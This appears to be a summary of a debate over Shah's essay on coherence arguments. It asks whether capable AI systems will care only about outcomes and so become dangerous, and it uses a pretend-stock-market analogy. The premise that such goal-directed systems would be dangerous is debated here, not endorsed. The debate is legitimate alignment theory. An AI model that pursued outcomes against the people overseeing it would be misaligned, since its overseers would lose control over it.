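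A commenter who defended Shah divided the argument into two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that still has to be given, and the second is that such an agent will be dangerous if it is capable enough. Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough without the first. The commenter agreed that training could supply the reason, and strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But this was a prediction about what developers would do, and no theorem excluded the alternative. In an earlier discussion of the essay, Shah had also named reinforcement learning as one reason to expect goal-directed systems.

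Part of the dispute was about what "coherence arguments" means. Another participant thought the essay's title was false because the term had always covered a wide range of reasoning, including arguments about training. Shah's defender used it only for the claim that agents good at steering towards outcomes will behave like expected utility maximisers.

Shah's defender also imagined a class of teenagers playing with a pretend stock market. They don't care about finishing with a lot of pretend money, but they love making the prices show funny numbers. The market would be full of obvious opportunities for profit that nobody took. The other participant replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to players with more coherent strategies. This would happen only if at least one player wanted to make a profit. Shah's defender answered that whether AI systems will care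 only about outcomes was the question in dispute.
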